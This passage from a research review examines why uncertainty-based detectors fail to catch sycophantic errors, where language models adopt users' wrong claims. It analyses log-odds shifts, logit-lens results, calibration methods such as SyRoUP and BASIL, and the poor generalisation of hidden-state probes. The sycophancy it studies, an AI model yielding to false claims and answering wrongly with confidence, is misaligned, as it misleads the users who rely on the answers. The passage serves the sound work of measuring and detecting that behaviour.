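Sycophancy benchmarks are prone to this problem because they often mix several kinds of pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that SycEval varies the timing and strength of the user's pushback together, with four escalating levels of rebuttal. An AUROC computed over all its replies would depend on how many came from each level, so two studies could disagree just because they sampled the levels differently.

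### Does a real push shift the log-odds?

The illustration assumes that a push adds to the log-odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this kind of additivity in a different setting. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered as a particular persona would, such as a narcissist, and also steered the model's activations towards that persona. Their formula adds the effects of the examples and the steering to the model's initial log-odds, with each further example counting for less. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit.

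When effects add in log-odds, the probability of an answer changes slowly at first, then quickly around 0.5, then slowly again. A small extra push can therefore flip an answer that earlier pushes barely affected. But examples of a persona differ from a user's claim, so this supports the form of the illustration more than applying it to sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues measured the shift for users' claims directly. The table shows averages over three sets of multiple-choice questions. For assertions, it shows the rise in the log-odds of the asserted answer against all other options. For doubts, it shows the fall in the log-odds of the doubted answer.

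| What the prompt adds | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 16.37 |
| The user doubts the right answer without naming another | 3.33 | 14.05 |
| A source described as reliable asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 24.97 |
| The user corrects a wrong answer | 5.91 | 19.06 |

A user's wrong claim shifted the model almost as much as a correct one, so the size of the shift is weak evidence of whether the user is right. To interpret the size, we also need to know how strongly the model favored its original answer. Qwen's average shift was about three times Llama's, yet on a broader mix of suggestions and doubts, Qwen changed its answer slightly less often (51.3% against 57.4%), probably because it started with much larger log-odds.

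With shifts this large, few answers may end up near the tie. Confidence is below 0.7 only when the log-odds are between −0.85 and 0.85. If the log-odds under pressure were spread evenly from −16 to 16, a detector with a threshold of 0.7 would flag only about 5% of answers.

### When the push differs between questions

The least realistic assumption is that every question receives the same push. If that were true, answers would flip in order of their initial log-odds, and a model's confidence before the push would perfectly predict which answers it gives up. In Hu and Qu's results, confidence was far from a perfect predictor. Under assertions without a stated source, the models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers overall and 77.3% of those with an initial confidence below 0.9. Answers with low initial confidence flipped more often, but many confident ones flipped too, as in the study by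 Guo and colleagues.

Unequal pushes can reduce detection to chance instead of reversing it. Suppose there are ten questions, two at each of the five initial log-odds, and one of each pair gets a push of 6 while the other gets none. The five right answers and the five wrong ones then have identical sets of confidences, so AUROC is 0.5. This all-or-nothing pattern may be closer to the published results than the fall to 0.125. It also fits the large jumps in probability in PARROT when GPT-4 switched to the claimed answer.

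Models also differ in how often they adopt the user's answer. In tests by Shapira and colleagues that mixed correct and incorrect suggestions, Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested eleven frontier models and found that their ranking when the user stated an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking when the user simply challenged the answer.

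One reason may be that a user who objects without naming an answer doesn't push the model towards any particular one. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated what a user does, such as repeating the question or objecting, from the answer the user names. Naming an answer accounted for nearly all of the effect. When the user only said that the answer seemed wrong, the model's answers became unstable but didn't shift towards a particular alternative. We might expect the model to remain somewhat uncertain when it makes errors of this kind, because several alternatives could replace the original answer. If so, detection should weaken less than when the user names a wrong answer.

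A push can be strong even where it barely changes an answer's probability. *Check My Work?* (2025) found that when a simulated student mentioned an answer, the probabilities of very likely and very implausible options barely changed. A push that shifted log-odds by the same amount at every starting probability would produce the same pattern. In the illustration, a push of 1.5 lowers the right answer's probability by 0.35 when the initial log-odds are 1, but by only 0.02 when they are 5. Measuring shifts in log-odds avoids mistaking a small change in probability for a weak push.

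### Questions the model does not know

In the cases so far, the model answered correctly on the neutral prompt. But *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) notes that errors from a model's own false beliefs usually show little uncertainty even without pressure. These errors are even harder to detect when the user shares the false belief.

Adding a sixth question, where the log-odds already favor the user's wrong answer by 1, illustrates this. Without a push, the model has a confidence of 0.73 in this wrong answer, and the AUROC for the six questions is 0.90. The three pushes lower the AUROC to 0.63, 0.44 and 0.10. Even a push of 1.5 now lowers it considerably, because the push raises the model's confidence in the existing error to 0.92.

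The effect is different if the model's initial answer and the user's suggestion are both wrong but don't match. Suppose the model's most likely answer for the capital of Australia is Melbourne and the user suggests Sydney. A mild push makes Sydney about as likely as Melbourne, so the model becomes less confident in an answer that was wrong anyway. Detection would improve at first, then get worse as the user pushed harder. Mild pressure could therefore weaken or improve detection on test sets with many questions the model can't answer correctly, depending on whether the user suggests the model's initial wrong answer or a different one.

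Some wrong answers are also very stable without any pressure. Tran followed 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B still answered wrongly after the user asked again. Further re-asking corrected two, and starting a new chat corrected none. A score that relies on the model wavering is unlikely to catch these errors.

### Longer answers and refusals

In the illustration, an answer is a single choice between two options. In a longer reply, the other tokens dilute that choice's effect on an average score, even when the ranking has reversed. At 4.5, this dilution would hide that the errors look more confident than the right answer, pulling AUROC up from 0.125 towards 0.5. Measured values close to chance can therefore occur even when the signal is reversed at the token that expresses the choice.

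Where that token comes in the reply also matters. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (2024) found the same pattern as Snel and Oh when a model made up answers to unanswerable questions. The model's uncertainty was high at the first token and then dropped sharply. Under a strong push, the model may be confident even at the first token, and scoring that token alone would then produce the reversed ranking.

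Refusals have an effect similar to that of a threshold. Suppose the five-question model refuses to answer whenever its confidence is below 0.7. At a push of 1.5, it refuses the only question it would have got wrong and one it would have got right, so its three remaining answers are all right. At 4.5, it refuses the only question it would have got right and the least confident of its errors, so its three remaining answers are all wrong. A study that discards refusals could find that the model is reliable under mild pressure and almost always wrong under strong pressure, even though it refuses equally often under both.

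Tran's tests show that even without a false suggestion, a model can refuse many questions it would answer correctly. Given the option to abstain, Qwen2.5-7B did so on 94% of the questions it kept getting wrong, but also on 62% of those it kept getting right. Real models also refuse for other reasons, such as the subject of the question, so their refusals may not follow confidence as closely as in the illustration.

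### What would contradict this explanation

If the explanation is right, then as the same wrong suggestion gets stronger, the model should become more confident in the answers it has switched to and less confident in the right answers it keeps. If the model instead stayed fully confident in its right answers until it switched, that would contradict a gradual push and support an all-or-nothing one. PARROT offers slight evidence for a gradual push, since GPT-4 became somewhat less confident in the right answers it kept, but the paper tested only one strength of suggestion.

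The account also predicts that errors under gentle pressure should be mostly uncertain ones, which makes them the easiest to detect. It would fail here if a user's tentative guess led to errors as confident as those that follow an expert's claim. The confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found after harmless changes of wording are already a difficulty. To fit the illustration, a prompt with no misleading suggestion would have to produce a large push on a few questions. This could happen if some answers depend heavily on the exact wording, but the illustration doesn't explain why they would.

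The most distinctive prediction is that confidence will have an AUROC clearly below 0.5 under strong pressure. No test described so far has shown this. The perplexity results by Sun and colleagues stay above 0.5, but they come from a trained classifier, which could have learned that low perplexity signals error. It would then score above 0.5 even if plain perplexity ranked the answers in reverse. A much better test would use plain perplexity or entropy, with the direction fixed in advance.

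High entropy when the user makes a strong, specific claim would also count against the explanation, because it would mean the model's answers were still split between its own knowledge and the user's view. Poor detection would then need another cause, such as correct answers becoming equally uncertain.

### What happens inside the model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for the point inside the model where the user's view starts to prevail. They tested seven models of similar size on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and the user said they believed a randomly chosen wrong option. The models agreed with the user on 63.7% of the questions on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

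To follow the preference through Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they used the logit lens. This technique takes the hidden state at each layer and converts it to token scores as if it were the last layer. For each option $x$, with $l_x$ its logit and $l_{\min}$ and $l_{\max}$ the lowest and highest of the four options' logits, they computed

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

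where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In Llama's first ten layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out. On neutral prompts, a preference for the right answer developed between layers 16 and 19. With the user's opinion in the prompt, the preference moved towards the user's answer instead, with a turning point at about layer 19 of 32. In Qwen, the shift came at about layer 22.

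When the prompt contained the user's opinion, Llama never formed a strong preference for the right answer. The opinion seems to have prevented that preference from forming, which differs slightly from the title's suggestion that the model first settles on the truth and then overrides it.

The score is limited evidence of confidence because it gives the leading option a value of about 1 even when a layer is close to a tie. Feng and colleagues avoid this by comparing the two logits directly. They also use a tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. The plain logit lens instead applies the final layer's decoding to earlier layers, which may represent information differently, so it might miss a preference that exists in layer 10.

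Wang and colleagues then compared the full output distributions with and without the user's opinion, layer by layer. The distributions diverged sharply only in the last layers, after the preference had shifted. (For Llama, the paper puts the peak divergence at about layer 23 in one place and at layer 32 in another.) To test for a causal effect, they replaced the activation at the peak layer in a run with the opinion with the one from a neutral run. This reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap increased it to 47%. But the swap was at layer 32, Llama's last, where replacing the state comes close to replacing the answer itself, so the result doesn't show where the model settled on that answer.

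Shapira and colleagues selected 1,000 of Llama's weights using only examples of sycophancy and set them to zero. The average shift caused by a user's wrong claim fell from 5.59 to 3.63, but the shift caused by a user's correction also fell, from 5.91 to 2.95. The model therefore seems to process false claims and useful corrections with some of the same components. This would help explain why its confidence can look similar after it accepts a false claim and after it accepts a true one.

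The output probabilities come after all of these layers and reflect only the net result. In the five-question illustration, we can calculate $d$ from them, but not $L$ or $s$. If the initial log-odds are 5 and the push is 4.5, log-odds of 0.5 remain in favor of the right answer. A question the model barely knew, with initial log-odds of 0.5 and no push, gives the same probabilities.

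## What recovers the signal that output probabilities lose?

Researchers have tried three remedies: asking the question again without the user's suggestion, adjusting the confidence estimate to account for the suggestion, and training probes on the model's hidden states. Asking again needs the least access to the model, but it can't show whether the user was right. Adjusting the estimate brings modest gains and needs labelled answers from similar users. Probes work very well on data like their training data but much worse on other data.

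### Asking again without the suggestion

When a user pressures the model, its output probabilities give only the net log-odds $d = L - s$, where $L$ is the model's own preference and $s$ is the user's push. Asking the same question with a neutral prompt gives $L$, and subtracting $d$ from $L$ gives $s$.

The procedure is to remove the user's view from the prompt, keeping the question and any facts, and run the new prompt in a fresh conversation. The two runs can be compared by their answers or by the probabilities the model assigns to the same answer under each prompt.

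The table gives the log-odds of the answer that the model chooses after a push of 4.5. Positive values favor that answer. The numbers are invented, and each question has two possible answers.

| Situation | Neutral log-odds | Log-odds after the push | Change | Did the model switch? | Is the answer right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User suggests a wrong answer and the model gives in | −3 | +1.5 | +4.5 | Yes | No |
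| User suggests a wrong answer and the model resists | +5 | +0.5 | −4.5 | No | Yes |
| User suggests the right answer, which the model already favored | +3 | +7.5 | +4.5 | No | Yes |
| User suggests the right answer, which the model would have missed | −2 | +2.5 | +4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| User suggests a wrong answer that the model already favored | +1 | +5.5 | +4.5 | No | No |

A switch requires the log-odds to be negative under the neutral prompt and positive after the push. Neither value alone can show a switch, because each reflects the model's answer to only one prompt. The size of the change isn't enough either, because it is +4.5 whenever the model gives the user's answer, even if it would have given that answer anyway.

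But a switch only shows that the answer depends on the user. The model switches both when it gives in to a wrong suggestion and when it accepts a useful correction, and its outputs don't distinguish the two cases. The comparison also misses errors that the model and the user share, because those errors produce no switch.

How often a switch signals an error depends on who knows more. Suppose the model is right on a share $p$ of neutral questions, users are right on a share $u$, their mistakes are independent, and the model always adopts the user's answer. With two possible answers per question,

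$$\text{precision} = \frac{p(1-u)}{p(1-u) + u(1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 0.8, 63% of the switches are errors when $u$ is 0.7, but only 31% are when $u$ is 0.9. The check catches 80% of the errors in both cases, but most of its flags are false alarms whenever users are more accurate than the model. It therefore works better for a general user asking about geography than for a specialist asking about their own field.

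Random sampling can also cause a model to switch answers. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) asked models each question ten times in neutral form and kept only the questions they got right more than half the time. This is safer than asking once, but a question that a model answers correctly only 40% of the time would still pass about one time in six.

For a long reply, a service that can score supplied text allows a finer comparison. It computes the probability of the same reply $y$ under the pressured prompt $x$ and the neutral prompt $x_0$:

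$$\Delta(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_0)$$

Tokens that are equally predictable under both prompts cancel out. If 39 tokens keep their probabilities and "Sydney" rises from 0.06 to 0.70, the difference in log probability is 2.46 however long the reply is, so the predictable words no longer hide the false one. But an opening such as "You're right" is also much less likely when the user has made no claim, so it is better to count only the words that state the answer.

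The comparison requires at least one extra answer and a rewritten prompt. Rewriting is a weak point in practice. When Shangguan and colleagues had Llama-2-7B rewrite its own prompts, the rewriting recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to three invented details. We also have little evidence on how well the comparison detects errors, because researchers mostly use neutral prompts to define sycophantic errors, as in the "Yes-Man" check, rather than to detect them.

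### When should the user's opinion count?

An opinion can be evidence, so a model that moves towards the user may be updating reasonably. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate reasonable updating from sycophancy by asking each question in three ways. One prompt describes a situation and a piece of evidence without any opinion. Another adds that a third party, identified only by a common first name, believes a certain outcome will occur. The last replaces that name with "I". The model states a probability as a percentage each time, and the sycophantic part of the shift is the change in log-odds between the last two prompts:

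$$\text{shift}_{\text{user}} = \log\frac{P_{\text{user}}}{1-P_{\text{user}}} - \log\frac{P_{\text{third}}}{1-P_{\text{third}}}$$

The questions are about how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether a culture would accept it. The table shows average shifts in log-odds.

| Model | From no opinion to the user's | From no opinion to a third party's | From a third party's to the user's |
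| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.161 | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551 | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.641 | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.294 | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.398 | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

Most of GPT-4o-mini's shift under pressure also occurs when the opinion is a stranger's, and the part specific to the user is smaller than Phi-4's. Comparing only neutral and pressured prompts would nevertheless make GPT-4o-mini look more sycophantic than Phi-4. GPT-4o-mini's user-specific shift would move an estimate from 50% to 52%, while Llama 3.2 1B's would move it from 50% to 76%. Firmer wording had more effect. Replacing "believes" with "is pretty sure" raised Llama 3.2 3B's user-specific shift from 0.62 to 0.86.

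Atwell and colleagues also check whether the model's estimates fit together. If $X$ is the outcome and $E$ the evidence, the model's own stated probabilities imply, by Bayes' rule,

$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)P(X)}{P(E \mid X)P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)(1-P(X))}$$

Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to a negotiation ending in a deal. It also assigns a 60% probability to the buyer raising the offer if there will be a deal, and 30% if there won't. By Bayes' rule, these estimates imply a 57% chance of a deal after the buyer raises the offer. If the model's actual estimate at that point is 60%, and it rises to 75% when the user predicts a deal, the user has moved it further from the implied 57%. If the estimate instead rises from 45% to 57%, the user has made it consistent with the model's other estimates, but for no good reason.

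The same pattern appears in BASIL's results. The user's opinion increased the error where the model's estimate was already too high and reduced it where the estimate was too low. The first result is true by construction, because BASIL looked at estimates that rose, and raising an estimate that is already too high always makes it worse. The experiment adds the size of the effects. Over all cases they nearly cancelled, with changes in root mean square error between −0.03 and +0.06.

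Those changes are small compared with the models' existing inconsistency. Even when the user gave no opinion, the six models' Bayesian errors ranged from 0.20 to 0.45, so a large error in one answer is weak evidence that the user caused it.

Both measures also assume how much weight the user's opinion deserves. $P^*$ gives it none, and the third-party comparison gives it the same weight as a stranger's. But a physician's opinion about their own patient should count for more than a stranger's. Even when BASIL shows that a model gave the user more weight than a stranger, the extra weight may be justified, and the answer may be true.

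The three-way design also reveals a problem that would be missed with only two prompts. After Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on estimates that followed Bayes' rule closely, its user-specific shift fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but its shift towards a third party rose from about zero to 0.657. The model now shifted towards third parties as well as the user, with little extra shift for the user.

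### Correcting the confidence estimate

Instead of generating a second answer, a detector can interpret the model's confidence differently depending on what the user did. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, build on Platt scaling, a standard method for turning a confidence score $Z$ into a probability $\hat{P}$ that the answer is right:

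$$\log\frac{\hat{P}}{1-\hat{P}} = \alpha Z + \beta$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are estimated from answers already labelled right or wrong, and fewer than 100 such answers can be enough. The SyRoUP method adds a vector $\mathbf{u}$ that records which of four things the user did: made no suggestion, made one without stating confidence, made one and said they were "about 20% sure", or made one and said they were "about 80% sure".

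$$\log\frac{\hat{P}}{1-\hat{P}} = \alpha Z + \gamma_1^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{u} + Z\,\gamma_2^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{u} + \beta$$

Here $\gamma_1$ raises or lowers the estimate for each kind of user behaviour, and $\gamma_2$ changes how much the model's confidence counts, so each kind gets its own Platt curve. As an invented example, suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 and $Z$ is the logarithm of that probability. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1.5$, the estimated chance of being right is 78% when the user makes no suggestion. If the fitted corrections for a confident suggestion are $\gamma_1 = -1.5$ and $\gamma_2 = -1$, the estimate falls to 47%.

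The formula limits what this correction can do. Among prompts of the same kind, SyRoUP keeps the original ranking of answers as long as higher confidence raises the estimate, so AUROC within that group doesn't change. If the fitted slope is negative, the ranking reverses, which would make the ranking worse when users are mostly right.

Sicilia and colleagues tested the method on 3,900 difficult questions and on 800 partial conversations whose outcome the model had to predict. They evaluated the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The table shows the Brier skill score, the percentage improvement over always using the average accuracy as the estimate. $Z$ comes from the probability of the answer's tokens.

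| Share of suggestions that were right | 0% | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, Platt scaling | 6.47 | 4.74 | 2.62 | 2.00 |
| Questions, SyRoUP | 7.34 | 4.85 | 7.32 | 13.14 |
| Conversations, Platt scaling | 1.04 | −0.24 | −0.16 | 1.40 |
| Conversations, SyRoUP | 6.67 | 4.31 | 2.28 | 6.16 |

On the questions, SyRoUP hardly helped when most suggestions were wrong, which is when sycophantic hallucinations are most common. It helped most when every suggestion was right, but much of that gain probably came from the gap in average accuracy between prompts with and without a suggestion. Right suggestions raised the models' accuracy by 20 to 30 points. If half the prompts contained a suggestion and overall accuracy was near 50%, predicting each group's average accuracy would already give a skill score of about 7% without using the model's confidence.

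For the conversations, ordinary Platt scaling had a skill score close to zero, so predictions from the token probabilities were barely better than always predicting the average accuracy. SyRoUP did better, but again part of the gain may come from the added information about whether there was a suggestion.

The method also depends on users knowing how reliable they are. When simulated users who said "20% sure" were right 20% of the time and those who said "80% sure" were right 80% of the time, the skill score for conversations rose from −0.55 to 5.01. When users were right half the time whatever confidence they stated, it rose only from −0.14 to 0.19. Real users probably fall in between, and the fitted numbers would need updating whenever the kind of user changed.

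For the conversations, Brier scores improved by 0.07 to 0.10 after suggestions that were all wrong, which seems to contradict the earlier evidence that pressure weakens detection. Sicilia and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates are generally robust to suggestions. However, the drop in accuracy could explain the improvement even if confidence scores separated right from wrong answers no better than before. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 36 points on average, and results are easier to predict when accuracy is far from 50%. If accuracy fell from 55% to 19%, a forecaster who always quoted the average accuracy would see their Brier score improve by 0.09.

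### Reading the hidden states

A probe might detect a conflict between what the model represents internally and what it writes. *Sycophantic Anchors* looks for the sentence in a model's reasoning that commits it to the user's wrong answer. It studies four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all of which reason step by step before answering. Each conversation builds up some personal or emotional context before the user asks a science question and suggests a wrong answer.

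To find the decisive sentence, Duszenko cut off the reasoning just before and just after each sentence and had the model finish it 20 times from each point. A sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowers the share of right answers by at least 50 percentage points. In one conversation, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and the user suggested tidal waves as the answer to a question about plate boundaries. The model favored the right answer until its reasoning cited the village, when the log-odds fell from +5.4 to −2.4.

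A probe then read the hidden state at the end of each sentence to distinguish sycophantic anchors from sentences that commit the model to the right answer. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so chance is 50%) was 74% to 85%. The same kind of probe reached only 55% to 68% just before the reasoning started. Much of the signal therefore appears while the model is writing, which fits Feng and colleagues' finding that preferences shift during reasoning.

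A monitor would mostly see ordinary sentences, though, and the probe was less accurate at separating anchors from those, at 73% to 78%. If it misclassified anchors and ordinary sentences at the same rate, a probe with 77% accuracy would wrongly flag four or five sentences in a typical 20-sentence chain of reasoning. The accuracy could also be overstated if sentences from the same conversation appeared in both the training and test sets, since the probe could learn to recognise the conversation.

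Duszenko also trained a classifier on the words alone, using a looser definition of an anchor (a change of 20 points). The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Model | Probe | Words alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

The hidden states have a large advantage only for the Llama model, and for Falcon the words did better. Duszenko suggests that Falcon's sycophancy may be mainly a matter of wording, or that the signal may lie in parts of the model that the probe didn't read. In the published version, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) favor the second explanation because Falcon combines a transformer with another architecture that keeps information in a separate running state, but they didn't probe that state to test this. The Falcon results are also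 hard to reconcile, since both versions report 79.3% for a probe at layer 34 in the main test and exactly 50% for that layer elsewhere.

Running a probe takes little computation, but labelling the data for this one required generating over 200,000 completions. The chain-of-embedding score needs no labels, though its tests involved no pressure from users. The Hypocrisy Gap combines a probe with a neutral prompt, but it clearly worked for only one of three models.

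### How much of a probe's success carries over?

Bajwa and Poesio measured how much worse a sycophancy probe performs on a new subject. In the training data, a professor states a belief about a city, a translation, a company or a general fact, and a scripted reply agrees or disagrees. The table compares the probe's catch rate on held-out examples of the same kind with its catch rate on the arithmetic claims described earlier. The catch rate is the share of sycophantic replies the probe finds at a 1% false-alarm rate.

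| Probe | AUROC, same subjects | Catch rate, same subjects | AUROC, arithmetic | Catch rate, arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of averages, last token | 0.976 | 86.2% | 0.879 | 20.0% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.975 | 85.9% | 0.847 | 5.2% |
| Logistic regression, learned token weights | 0.974 | 86.5% | 0.861 | 5.0% |
| Logistic regression, all tokens | 0.970 | 79.0% | 0.825 | 4.6% |
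| Difference of averages, all tokens | 0.928 | 60.2% | 0.802 | 1.8% |

The "difference of averages" probes use the direction from the average activation of honest replies to the average for sycophantic ones. The top three probes are almost tied on familiar subjects, but one of them catches about four times as many sycophantic replies as the others on arithmetic. A developer who had results only for the familiar subjects couldn't have predicted this gap.

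Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that the probes may partly detect agreement with the user, whether or not the user is right. In the training data, 29% of the honest replies agree with a user who is right. By a rough calculation, a detector that recognised only agreement would therefore have an AUROC of 0.855 and catch about 3.4% of sycophantic replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. If a similar share of honest replies agree with the user in arithmetic, most of the probes did about as well there as this detector would. They did much better on the familiar subjects, so they had learned something beyond agreement, but it may not have carried over to arithmetic.

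The arithmetic test was also an easy one, because it still used the professor and the one-line reply. The performance of Shapira and colleagues' probe dropped more when the kind of pressure changed.

Detectors of ordinary hallucinations have the same problem. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained several of these detectors on Llama-2-7B's hidden states for RAGTruth answers, then tested them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Overall AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55.

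They also found that a good score on RAGTruth can be misleading. The dataset mixes question answering, summarisation and writing text from structured data. In the structured-data task, 86% of the answers contain hallucinations, compared with about half in the others. Labelling every answer in that task a hallucination, and no others, gave an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, the leading detector, had 0.73 overall but only 0.40 to 0.64 within the separate tasks. A sycophancy probe trained on mixed prompts could likewise score well by recognising the type of prompt rather than sycophancy.

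Even a probe that generalised might miss errors that the model represents as true. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang and colleagues found that hidden-state probes, perplexity and entropy all detected errors less well as the link between surnames and personal facts grew stronger. They then looked for the same effect in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, which they grouped by how often the names in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Every detector did worse as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance where it was highest.

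These errors came from associations in the training data rather than pressure from a user, so they don't show that probes must fail on sycophantic hallucinations. A model that answers "Canberra" on a neutral prompt has the right fact available somewhere, and a probe may be able to find it. Detection is harder when a user repeats a misconception that the model has already learned, because the model's confidence, hidden states and neutral answer may all support the user's claim.

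### Working through an interface without probabilities

Someone who can only send prompts and read replies can still ask the question again without the suggestion, and repeating each prompt gives rough probabilities. If "Canberra" appears in nine of ten neutral replies and three of ten pressured ones, the estimated fall in log-odds is about 2.6 (after adding half a reply to each count to avoid infinite values). With ten replies per prompt, the largest fall this method can measure is about 6.1. The average shift of 16.37 that Shapira and colleagues measured in Qwen2.5-7B would exceed that limit, but the change in answer would still be obvious.

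BASIL was designed for this kind of access and uses only percentages that the model states. Separating the user's influence from a stranger's takes three prompts per question. The Bayesian check also needs the model's estimates of how likely the outcome is before the evidence, and how likely the evidence is with and without the outcome.

SyRoUP can also use stated confidence, such as a rating from 1 to 10, but the user of the interface still has to collect answers and label them right or wrong. The gains were also smaller. For the conversations, the skill score rose from 0.99 to 2.23 with well-calibrated users but fell from 0.94 to 0.06 with the others.

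Hidden states can't be read without access to the model's weights. If the service shows the model's reasoning, a classifier trained on the text of that reasoning is a possible substitute, since it matched or beat the hidden-state probe on two of Duszenko's four models. Asking the model to explain its answer is less promising, because Sicilia and colleagues found that only 1.5% of the explanations they examined mentioned relying on the user's suggestion.

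Stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers can fail for the same reason as token probabilities. Wang and colleagues could use only these two measures for GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, and both rose as the names in the question and answer became more closely associated.
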